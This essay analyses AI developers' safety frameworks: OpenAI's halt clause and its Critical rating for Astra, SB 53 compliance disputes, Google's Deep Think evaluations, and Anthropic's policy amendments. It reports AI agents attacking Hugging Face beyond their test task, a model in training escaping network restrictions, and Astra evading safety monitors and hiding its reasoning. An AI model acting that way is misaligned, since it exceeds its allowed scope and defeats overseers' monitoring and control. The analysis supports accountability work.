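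As for the broad goal, Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents had "broad hacking assignments". Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. They did so because they inferred that it might hold the answers to their test. Choosing a real company as the target took more initiative than the condition requires. OpenAI could point out that the test encouraged complex attacks, which gave the models more of a push than a bare objective would have, but that push was towards the exercises in the test.

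OpenAI would also object that a company whose credentials are exposed online may not be a hardened target, however the report described it. The models may have combined known techniques in a new order, which is only modestly novel. And the framework refers to what "a model" can do, while over 700 agents took part, according to The Western Journal's account of the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research. That last objection is weak, because OpenAI says it will measure a model with "the best presently-available scaffolds", meaning the software around a model that helps it to act. If hundreds of copies working together achieve more than one, a test of the model's full ability should include running hundreds together.

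Either condition is sufficient, so the critics do not need to win the argument about severity. Their stronger argument is that the models planned and carried out a new attack on a defended company without being instructed to. This argument depends on how well defended Hugging Face was and how new the attack was, and OpenAI's own descriptions favour the critics on both points.

### What OpenAI answered

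OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether the models met the Critical standard. A spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. On 28 July OpenAI added to its disclosure that it would then take the matter to the Safety Advisory Group and a board committee "under our Preparedness Framework". OpenAI did not report either body's conclusions in its posts of August and early September.

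In its 7 August post about Astra, OpenAI said it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High and not at Critical. It gave no reasons and did not say whether it had reviewed the rating after the break-in. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August attributes most of the attack to the research prototype, which makes the High rating for GPT-5.6 Sol easier to defend. The report has sections on the events, lessons for security and alignment, and the company's plans, but none on how either model rates under the framework.

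OpenAI came closest to classifying the prototype in its statements about Astra. On 1 September, it described Astra as "the first model we are designating at this level", so an earlier model could have reached the level without being designated. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra "our first model to reach the Critical level". If OpenAI meant this literally, it had decided that the prototype fell short. But it may have meant only models intended for release, in which case the prototype has no public rating.

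One possible explanation is that OpenAI deactivated the prototype after the incident, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access, so a Critical rating would have required little more for that model. The rating would still have mattered for the record and for how carefully OpenAI treated what it developed next. Another possible explanation is that the framework mainly covers deployments and OpenAI never planned to release the prototype, although the framework also covers significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally and requires safeguards for a Critical model during development "irrespective of deployment plans". According to The Next Web, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

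Johnston also brought up the February dispute. OpenAI had said it was required to have safeguards against misalignment only for a model with long-range autonomy, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. The model that hacked Hugging Face "clearly has long-range autonomy", Johnston told Nolan, "so where are the safeguards now". His premise is hard to dispute, since OpenAI's own example of what a model with long-range autonomy could do without human direction is a cyberattack.

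The answer to his question depends on what counts as deployment. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every evaluation in which a model used tools. The disputed clause requires safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI may therefore have had some of the required safeguards for those deployments but lacked them where the break-in began. Its technical report estimates, in another passage The Western Journal quotes, that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

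### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI shared more detail about Astra. It first tested the model on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model writes exploits for known flaws, and Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another version from 20 severe, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days while working on it. In assessments led by human experts, Astra found and combined unknown flaws in a hardened browser and then in a hardened operating system, where it went from an ordinary user's privileges to full control.

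The company does not say which of the two conditions this evidence satisfies. Its short description of Astra resembles the exploit condition. OpenAI says the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This wording is looser than the framework's because it omits the words about severity, and a model that works without step-by-step guidance might still need some human help. OpenAI quotes the full condition later in the same post, so it was probably simplifying.

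The examples are more informative than the summary. Full control of an operating system is close to what Johnston had guessed OpenAI might require, and the company could use it to distinguish Astra from the prototype. But OpenAI's published examples involve a JavaScript engine, a browser and an operating system. If these are enough for "many" critical systems, OpenAI takes "many" to mean a few important ones, which is fewer than the phrase "all software" suggests. It may have tested more than it described. OpenAI did not explain how it applied the attack condition to either model, so the two cannot be compared on that condition.

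### From "cannot rule out" to release

The order of events matters because the duty to halt applies to a Critical model, and for several weeks OpenAI had not decided whether Astra was one. Its own posts, together with Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), give this sequence:

| Date (2026) | OpenAI's announcement or action |
|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, and pauses internal work on Astra that does not yet meet stricter security requirements |
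| 18 August | It announces a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models intended for release; its largest planned run remains on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run |
| 1 September | It designates Astra Critical and judges the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | It begins to release Astra, first to a limited set of organisations |

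Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported on 18 August that the company had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk. But in its post that day, OpenAI said only that Astra "may" meet the Critical threshold, based on preliminary evidence.

The timing of the two-week pause is also unclear. OpenAI says the pause followed the Hugging Face incident but gives no dates. If it began when the company contained the incident, on about 20 July, it ended before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August. In that case, the pause was a response to the break-in, and only the later restrictions could count as a response to Astra's abilities.

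### What the halt clause requires

In the Critical row for cybersecurity, OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Specifying a safeguard means describing it, and "would meet" can apply to one that has not been built. By itself, the clause therefore allows OpenAI to resume development once it has written down an adequate standard, before it builds the safeguards.

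The framework separately requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, which demands more than the halt clause. OpenAI must halt development until it has an adequate standard, and may then continue only with safeguards that work. A company that resumed training after completing the standard but before completing the safeguards would satisfy the halt clause but break the other commitment.

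OpenAI could have avoided any halt by writing the standard for Critical in advance, and it seems to have planned to do so. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. The safeguards appendix in that version gives examples only for High. OpenAI did not promise an update, but without one, Astra approached the threshold while the published framework still had no Critical standard, which is the situation the halt clause addresses.

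The clause does not require OpenAI to publish the standard, so the company may have had an internal one. By 7 August it had stricter security requirements for Astra and was measuring its internal work against them. According to the post of 18 August, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity, and in the most serious cases staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false or else pause the work. In its post of 1 September, under the heading "Safeguards required for critical capabilities", OpenAI said that its safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from using Astra for serious attacks and must "rapidly detect and contain" dangerous actions by the model itself. That comes close to a standard, although it includes no measure for "robustly".

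It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were good enough during development. OpenAI's statement that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk is about release. OpenAI does report encouraging results on Astra's behaviour. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. But the safety overview of 3 September also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. Those monitors were one of the main protections during development. OpenAI says its evidence comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to hide, and that Astra breaks security rules less often overall. Both points make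 the results less alarming, but the results still weaken the case for relying on the monitors.

### Was a partial pause a halt?

OpenAI did not halt Astra's development in the ordinary sense. It wrote on 18 August that "some Astra training and evaluations" met its new requirements and that smaller-scale training was continuing. It said it had "slowed the pace of scaling" and "delayed parts of Astra's development". The clause has no exception for small runs, and OpenAI could easily have written "slow" or "restrict" instead of "halt".

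OpenAI later made a fuller stop. On 20 September, a model in training got past the company's network restrictions and reached the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The breach prompted this stop, and the halt clause played no evident part in it. Still, the stop weakens the argument that it was unreasonable to expect OpenAI to take the word "halt" literally.

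OpenAI could reasonably argue that its duty to halt had not yet arisen, because it did not know until 1 September that Astra was Critical and by then it had the requirements in place. Its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September do not mention the halt clause. But OpenAI had handled the same uncertainty differently at the High level, where it treated both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule the capability out. A halt costs far more than the safeguards for High, so a company might want firmer evidence before it stops. Still, the condition describes what a model can do, and Astra could presumably do much the same things on 7 August as on 1 September. If the duty begins only with a formal designation, OpenAI can put off the duty by delaying the designation.

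OpenAI could also say that "further development" means making a model more capable. On this view, OpenAI halted the relevant development by holding back its largest run, and was right to continue evaluations because it needed them to find out whether Astra was Critical and whether the safeguards worked. The framework does say that the Safety Advisory Group will try to recommend steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The argument is persuasive for evaluations but less so for the smaller training runs, because training a model is developing it, even if OpenAI used those runs partly to check its safeguards.

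The interpretation that best matches what OpenAI did applies the clause to each activity separately, so every piece of work on Astra stops until it has a security standard and meets it. OpenAI moved its research over in this way, starting with safety work, and kept the large run on hold while it "established higher bars" for that kind of training. This interpretation serves the purpose of the clause quite well, but it makes the clause much weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI would never have to stop anything it considered secure.

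The pause did not amount to a halt in development, but OpenAI broke its commitment only if a halt was required. That depends on when Astra became Critical and whether OpenAI had by then specified standards substantive enough to count. The company's posts suggest that it had such standards early for some work and late for the largest runs, which it held back. Critics therefore have the strongest case against the smaller-scale training of Astra that continued after 7 August, under security rules that OpenAI had only just written and did not publish in full. Outsiders would need OpenAI's internal documents to determine whether it broke the commitment.

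Still, the pause was not trivial. Forlini notes that it was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, and Mia Glaese, who leads its safety work, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". The restrictions may have reduced the risk as much as a complete halt would have, but OpenAI had promised a halt in its framework.

### The promised rewrite

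On 18 August OpenAI also said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring the new safeguards together and better reflect the abilities of future models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of the company's main safety document. OpenAI designated Astra two weeks later, under the old version of the framework.

It is not entirely clear who is doing the rewriting. OpenAI disputes reports that it dissolved its preparedness team in July and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*, The Next Web).

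As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version. Its fullest policy statement since the summer, *Managing frontier AI risk* of 18 November, describes how the company contains models during research, monitors them in internal use and protects them after release. IT之家 reports that OpenAI now asks for a "safety case", a structured argument that a model is safe enough, throughout training, and that it can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Rules like these could become part of a Critical standard and would make it easier to tell whether OpenAI had specified one, but they do not address how the threshold is defined.

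A proposal of 30 November would bear more directly on the halt. According to the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), OpenAI called on all leading developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. A developer would first show that it could monitor its model's behaviour well enough. The present clause requires OpenAI to stop only after a model has crossed the threshold, and it was so hard to apply because for weeks in August OpenAI could not tell whether Astra had done so. A duty to have the safeguards ready beforehand would remove most of that difficulty. But OpenAI proposed this as a rule for the industry and has not added it to its own framework, where "all severity levels", "many", "hardened", "novel" and "halt" remain as they were in April 2025.

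## Which document binds the developer, and which releases does it cover?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains the disputed clauses on misalignment and on halting development. But OpenAI has named a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under SB 53, and that document contains neither clause. Anthropic had made a similar division shortly before the law took effect in January. Critics and developers can therefore disagree about which document applies as well as what its wording means. They have also disagreed about whether a framework covers a particular release.

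### How OpenAI's two frameworks differ

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers disasters starting at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer Frontier Governance Framework has a much lower threshold and includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The list of dangers is different too. OpenAI names four categories:

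- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model

The Preparedness Framework has no formal category for manipulation or for loss of control as such.

The newer document covers the models that Californian and European law single out, partly by the amount of computing used to train them. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and "in some cases internally" where the risk is that a model evades oversight. OpenAI does not specify which cases. In California the document is the company's framework, but in the European Union it is the public summary of a separate Safety and Security Framework.

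The newer document has no rule that ties safeguards against misalignment to a level of cyber capability, and no promise to halt development. OpenAI comes closest to such a promise when it writes that it may approve a model for "continued development" if the remaining risk is acceptable. It states that unacceptable risk must stop deployment but does not say the same about development, though a reader could infer it.

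The February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which Nolan reported as an alleged violation of SB 53, rested on the Preparedness Framework. If the duty to follow a framework applies only to the document a developer names for that purpose, the same complaint would be harder to bring against a model released after May. The duty might not apply at all to the dispute over whether OpenAI really halted work on Astra.

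Critics could reply that OpenAI has tied the documents together. It wrote that the two "together describe" its practices, and the newer one refers readers to an appendix of the older one for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. But a reference for more detail is a weak basis for reading every promise in the Preparedness Framework into the newer document. Another part of the law may apply whatever the Preparedness Framework's status. According to ZwillGen, a law firm, large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, and a false claim about following the Preparedness Framework might count as one.

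### The complaint about missing tiers

In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported on 14 September that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The complaint concerned GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, released in June, July and September respectively. The group reads the Frontier Governance Framework as requiring OpenAI to assess each new model in all four categories and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each. The system cards for the three models mention no tiers.

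Tyler Johnston said that the law lets companies choose their rules but that afterwards "you have to follow through". The group was most concerned about loss of control, because OpenAI does not rate models for it under the Preparedness Framework either. Loss of control was also the danger readers most wanted its judgement on after the July break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied. It added that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". Neither statement explains why the tiers were missing.

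The complaint claims that OpenAI promised both to place each model in a tier and to tell the public which tier. The text supports one of these claims more strongly than the other.

### Did OpenAI promise to assign tiers?

When OpenAI introduces the tiers, it writes that it estimates risks with them "where appropriate and practicable", which leaves room to do without them. Elsewhere its wording is firmer. Before deployment, models "undergo" evaluations designed to indicate whether they have reached a new tier, and when OpenAI decides whether to accept the remaining risk, it will "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". It is hard to see how staff could review a category's tiers without forming a view about which tier, if any, the model has reached.

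The procedures OpenAI describes in this document bind it until it amends them, because it wrote the document for a law that requires developers to do what their frameworks set out. OpenAI might object that it wrote most of this in the present tense, as a description of what it does. That would be a fair point about an ordinary policy document, since a company can change its practices without breaking a promise, but OpenAI knew what the law required when it chose the wording.

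The promise still does not extend to all four categories, as a comparison with the Preparedness Framework shows:

| Category | Tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework | Counterpart in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | Tier 2 corresponds to High, Tier 3 to Critical |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three | Tier 2 corresponds to High, Tier 3 to Critical, for biology and chemistry |
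| Harmful manipulation | None | None |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly labelled exploratory | None for the whole category; AI self-improvement covers part of it |

OpenAI defines no risk tiers for manipulation. The passage refers to "this risk tier" as though a table had once followed, but there is no table. OpenAI says that it is at an early stage in assessing these risks and that monitoring after release may address them better than testing beforehand. The Midas Project's complaint fails for this category because OpenAI could not assign a tier it had not defined.

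Loss of control is different because OpenAI writes that it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and it lists that category alongside cyber offence and weapons. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory too, apart from the risks connected with self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially, but a provisional tier can still be in use. The qualification in OpenAI's introductory sentence might excuse it from placing Astra in a tier if it thought doing so impracticable, but the company has not claimed this in its published replies.

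A tier has fewer consequences than a rating of High or Critical. The document does not list mitigations for each tier, although Forlini writes that OpenAI has committed to different ones for each. OpenAI says it "tailors" its measures to a model's capability and to how it releases the model, and that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too great. A Tier 2 finding on loss of control would inform the deployment decision but would not require any particular safeguard.

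So OpenAI committed to judging before deployment, in three of the four categories, whether a model had reached a new tier. The system cards cannot show whether it made these judgments internally.

### Did it promise to publish them?

OpenAI does not say anywhere that it will publish a model's tiers. It says that it documents the "results" of its risk assessments in a Safety and Security Model Report, and that it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports when a model launches. "Details" is so broad that a developer would satisfy it by publishing test scores without a tier.

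The first statement helps the critics more, because OpenAI adds that these model reports are what Californian law calls transparency reports. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains that a developer must post such a report on its website before it makes a new frontier model available to third parties. ZwillGen notes that a system card can serve as the report. This suggests that OpenAI promised to record its results in a document that the law requires it to publish. Those results include the risk tier, if OpenAI estimates risk in tiers.

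This is a good argument, but it takes several steps to infer a promise that OpenAI could have stated in one sentence. The law also lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It is hard to see why a tier number would need that protection, since OpenAI publicly announced Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity.

That rating also provides OpenAI's best defence. Tier 3 for cyber offence repeats the definition of Critical, including both of its alternative conditions, so when OpenAI reported that Astra is Critical, it reported the Tier 3 result under another name. Likewise, Tier 2 for biology repeats the High threshold's test of meaningful help to a novice. A court might still want the tier itself, but readers have lost no information in these two categories. Less conveniently for OpenAI, the repetition also means that the phrases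 that made the Critical threshold so hard to apply, such as "all severity levels" and "hardened targets", are now in the document that the company has designated under SB 53.

No translation is available for loss of control. OpenAI places a model in Tier 1 if it can complete complicated, many-step tasks but falls short of human experts, and deceives only in narrow situations when prompted to. A Tier 2 model works roughly as well as an expert on long projects and can "reliably evade detection" across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). A Tier 3 model surpasses the best experts in most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

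OpenAI published evidence on these matters. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on alignment, which OpenAI revised six days after release to acknowledge more of its limits. Among other things, the company clarified that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in all settings. OpenAI also reported in its safety overview that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors. Forlini's statement that no section of the system cards corresponds to any of the four categories is therefore too strong, unless it refers only to headings.

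But this evidence does not settle which tier Astra belongs in. The finding about monitors resembles the wording of Tier 2, which concerns whether a model is capable of evading them, so the finding is relevant even though the testers had told Astra to try. However, OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and it thought the risk might be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning, so Astra may not meet the "reliably" standard. The tiers also combine skill with stealth, and OpenAI does not explain where a model belongs if it works like an expert but hides its intentions badly.

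The Midas Project's complaint is strongest on loss of control. OpenAI published evidence about this risk but not the conclusion its own procedure calls for, and an outsider cannot supply that conclusion. The text contains no express promise to publish tiers, but it does contain an implied promise to publish OpenAI's results, which OpenAI probably fell short of here.

### What "foundation" can and cannot answer

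OpenAI's reply to Forlini repeats a sentence from its May announcement of the Frontier Governance Framework. In that announcement, OpenAI also said the framework "applies relevant parts" of the Preparedness Framework's approach to particular legal obligations. On the most favourable interpretation, OpenAI carries out one assessment under the older framework and uses the result to satisfy the newer one. There is nothing improper in that, since a company need not test a model's hacking ability twice just because two documents call for the result.

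The reply holds only where the frameworks coincide, so it is persuasive for cybersecurity and biology but less so for loss of control, where they overlap only partly. When OpenAI revised the Preparedness Framework, Fortune (2025) described its concerns as including the possibility that models would "self-improve and escape human control". The Midas Project's claim that the older framework omits loss of control is therefore too broad if it means that the framework ignores the danger. But OpenAI formally rates only self-improvement. Its newer definition of loss of control also covers models that deceive people or act against people's intentions without improving themselves, and a self-improvement rating does not measure those risks.

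Calling the Preparedness Framework the foundation also does not settle which document OpenAI has to follow. OpenAI may well have designed its practices around that framework and written the other document afterwards, for regulators. But it chose to designate the later document, and a developer cannot treat that choice as a formality when the document requires more than the developer usually does.

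No public authority appears to have taken up the point. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent practices, but does not mention SB 53 or the tiers. The state may still settle the question as it begins to apply SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report written with colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California makes at that stage. The report says SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. For that purpose, leaving out a conclusion about loss of control creates a real gap, though it does little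 harm to publish a Critical rating without a number.

### Why Anthropic keeps two documents

Anthropic separated its promises more explicitly. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. The compliance framework covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. Anthropic says the framework also describes a tiered system for evaluating models, the company's "approach to mitigations", and how the company protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and responds to safety incidents.

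Gallagher regards this as a way to keep the promises that matter from being legally enforceable. In her view, no one can enforce the detailed Responsible Scaling Policy, while the enforceable compliance framework is vague and much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations attached to them. She adds that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the compliance framework, because the company designed it to be easy to comply with.

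Anthropic's summary is compatible with her description, because a company can explain its approach to mitigations without tying any of them to a tier, as OpenAI did in its document. Gallagher predicted that if the developer with the best reputation for safety minimised its binding commitments, the rest of the industry would follow. OpenAI's framework fits that prediction, although OpenAI may simply have responded to the same law in the same way.

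Anthropic justified the division by writing that the Responsible Scaling Policy remains "our voluntary safety policy" and reflects what the company believes best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" what regulators require. A reasonable defence is that knowledge about AI risks changes quickly, and a company may want to commit publicly to a measure before it is sure it can carry it out. If every such commitment exposed the company to penalties, its lawyers would delete the ambitious ones, and the public would learn less about what the developer was trying to do. Statutes also set definitions and required contents that may suit a safety team's own policy badly.

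Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because, it argued, writing existing transparency practices into law would stop developers from "quietly" abandoning them as models improve or competition grows. The same reasoning applies to commitments about safeguards, but the law gives little of that protection to a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy. Two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a new version of its voluntary policy that openly dropped its pledge to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Because the pledge was in that policy, the duty to follow a published framework gave outsiders little basis for opposing the change.

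Gallagher's objection to the contents of the binding document seems stronger than her objection to there being two documents. Readers can cope with two documents if each has a clear status, and Anthropic told its readers the status of each. OpenAI was less clear. It described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation but designated a different framework under the law. When critics complained about the designated framework, OpenAI pointed to the Preparedness Framework. It could also answer a complaint about the Preparedness Framework by saying that it had designated the other one.

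### When does an updated model need a new evaluation?

Once readers agree on which document applies, they still have to decide which releases it covers. Developers now change their products every few weeks, often by adjusting an existing model or giving it longer to reason, so repeating every test each time would be impractical. Google's Frontier Safety Framework therefore calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

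On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that the Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations", which it said confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

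In ordinary English, a rise from 31.1% to 84.6% is a material increase in performance. Gemini 3 Pro is the right baseline because Google relied on its tests of that model, and the comparison shows whether the new product could do much more than the model Google had tested. Google could object that the comparison is unfair because Deep Think reasons for longer than the ordinary model, and that the proper baseline is the previous version of Deep Think. But that baseline would measure how much the February update had improved the mode.

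A better defence is that ARC-AGI-2 does not measure anything dangerous. Its puzzles are not directly connected to weapons or hacking, and a model might improve greatly at them without becoming more useful to an attacker. Google might also have tested Gemini 3 Pro so thoroughly, and given it so much time to reason, that a new mode could reveal nothing the tests had missed. Both arguments are plausible, but the phrase Gallagher quotes refers to performance in general, not just on dangerous tasks. A large gain in general reasoning is also a good reason to check whether the earlier tests still hold. In its own framework, OpenAI treats what a model does in a single round of testing as a lower bound on what it may do in use.

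Google's first answer suggested that it did not have this duty, but its second may show that Google met the duty anyway. The quoted words require evaluations and do not mention publication, so Google complied if the additional evaluations covered the dangers in the framework. However, the spokesperson did not say what the evaluations covered. "Safety evaluations" can include ordinary checks for offensive or harmful content, which would not show whether a model had come closer to a dangerous capability.

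Gallagher also makes a more serious suggestion, that Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. She infers this only from the size of the gain and the new model's release seven days later, and Google's statement contradicts it. The timing is suggestive, because Google had evidently almost finished Gemini 3.1 Pro when it updated Deep Think. But Google may still have improved Deep Think separately, or used some of the same techniques in both products.

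If Gallagher is right, the wording of the framework hardly matters, because Google's first answer was false and its users had access to an unannounced frontier model for a week. Even then, Google may have evaluated that model in time, since a model card published on 19 February presumably rests on earlier tests, some perhaps run before Deep Think's release. Google could resolve the question by stating which model Deep Think used on 12 February and when it completed the evaluations.

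### "Experimental" and "not a frontier model"

Developers had given similar reasons for publishing less in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public that March and published its model card only some weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google's reason is weaker, because an experimental model can help a malicious user as much as a finished one if the public has access to it. OpenAI's could be right, since a model that is no more capable than its predecessors may add little risk, but OpenAI itself decided whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model.

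SB 53 leaves less room for such labels. According to Mayer Brown, the duty to post a report begins when a developer makes a new frontier model available to third parties, so calling the release experimental should make no difference. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.6 preview, even though that too was an early version. Because the law defines "frontier model" partly by computing power, a developer cannot take a model out of the category merely by calling it something less.

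Some updates are hard to classify under the law. If Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, as Google maintained, it is doubtful that a new mode of an old model counts as a new frontier model, however much better it performs. OpenAI's rules for updating its reports leave similar room for judgement. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to revise a report if it has reason to believe the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined", for example because further training has materially changed what the model can do. OpenAI also reviews the reports on its most capable models every six months, but considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A developer in Google's position in February, with a stronger model a week from release, could have relied on that exception.

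## Does amending a commitment settle what it required?

A developer can respond to a dispute over its framework by changing the text. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy repeatedly since 2023, and after several revisions readers accused it of going back on its word. In each case, they had to decide what kind of change Anthropic had made.

A clarification states more clearly what the old wording already required. An amendment changes what the developer must do from a certain date, and the old wording still governs what it did before then. In a reinterpretation, the developer gives the old wording a new meaning and applies that meaning to its past actions. Critics would say OpenAI did this when it explained the "intended meaning" of its clause on misalignment.

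Suppose a developer skips a safeguard in January and publishes new wording in February that does not require it. The developer broke its commitment in January if the new wording is an amendment, but not if it only clarifies what the commitment already meant. A developer therefore has a reason to call any change a clarification. One way to check is to look for something that the old wording required and the new wording does not. If there is such a requirement, the change is more than a clarification.

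### Which insiders did Anthropic exclude in May 2025?

Anthropic groups its safeguards into sets called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The ASL-3 Standard has a deployment part, which protects against misuse, and a security part, which protects the model's weights from theft. Anthropic requires both once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its first model deployed under this standard (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Eight days earlier, it had changed a footnote about which attackers the security part must stop.

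The main text of Anthropic's policy lists "internal employees" among the attackers both before and after the change, and a footnote qualifies those words. Version 2.1, dated 31 March, promised controls to "mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised to address only "basic insider risk" and excluded all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". It defined sophisticated insiders by their access rather than their skill, as people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access.

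| Employee | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Has no access to systems that process the weights, and acts alone | In scope | In scope |
| Has such access or can request it, and acts alone | In scope, unless "most insider risk" leaves this person out | Out of scope |
| Works for a foreign state, but is not highly sophisticated | Not excluded by the footnote | Out of scope |
| Works for a foreign state and is highly sophisticated | Out of scope | Out of scope |

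Anthropic lowered the requirement when it excluded employees who have access to the weights and act alone, the group that matters most. These employees are much better placed than others to steal the weights, so a company that protected its weights only from employees who cannot reach them could hardly claim to have dealt with most of the risk from insiders. This holds even if, as Anthropic could argue, "most insider risk" had always left room to exclude some people and only a minority of its staff can reach the weights.

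The change for employees working for a state is smaller than it looks, because the main text of version 2.1 already excluded state programmes that target Anthropic through "insider compromise". The new footnote also created problems. Anthropic does not explain whether criminal groups and corporate spies, which otherwise remain in scope, are still in scope if they bribe an engineer who has access. An employee who could request access but has not done so also fits the definitions of both a basic and a sophisticated insider.

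In the changelog at the end of the policy, Anthropic argued that the dangers in question did not warrant protection against these insiders. It thought that a weapons disaster would require many people to have an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It also thought that few employees could steal a model anyway, and that the danger from automated AI research came mainly from models sabotaging the company from within, which has little to do with stolen weights.

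The argument about weapons is open to question, since one thief could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded model. Anthropic could not patch a stolen copy as it can patch a jailbreak. But even a good argument of this kind would justify changing the rule without showing what the old rule required. In the changelog, Anthropic did not claim that the old footnote had always meant this, only that it had not "explicitly" excluded the other insiders. By the company's own account, this was an amendment, although it called the change "a minor revision" on its version history page.

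The day after the release, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, welcomed the new protections but accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" so that it could meet its requirements (*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, 2025). He was right that the bar had dropped. The timing makes the motive he alleged plausible, but it does not show that Anthropic would have failed the earlier standard. "Quietly" is fair because Anthropic did little to publicize the change, though it did record it in the public changelog, as its policy required.

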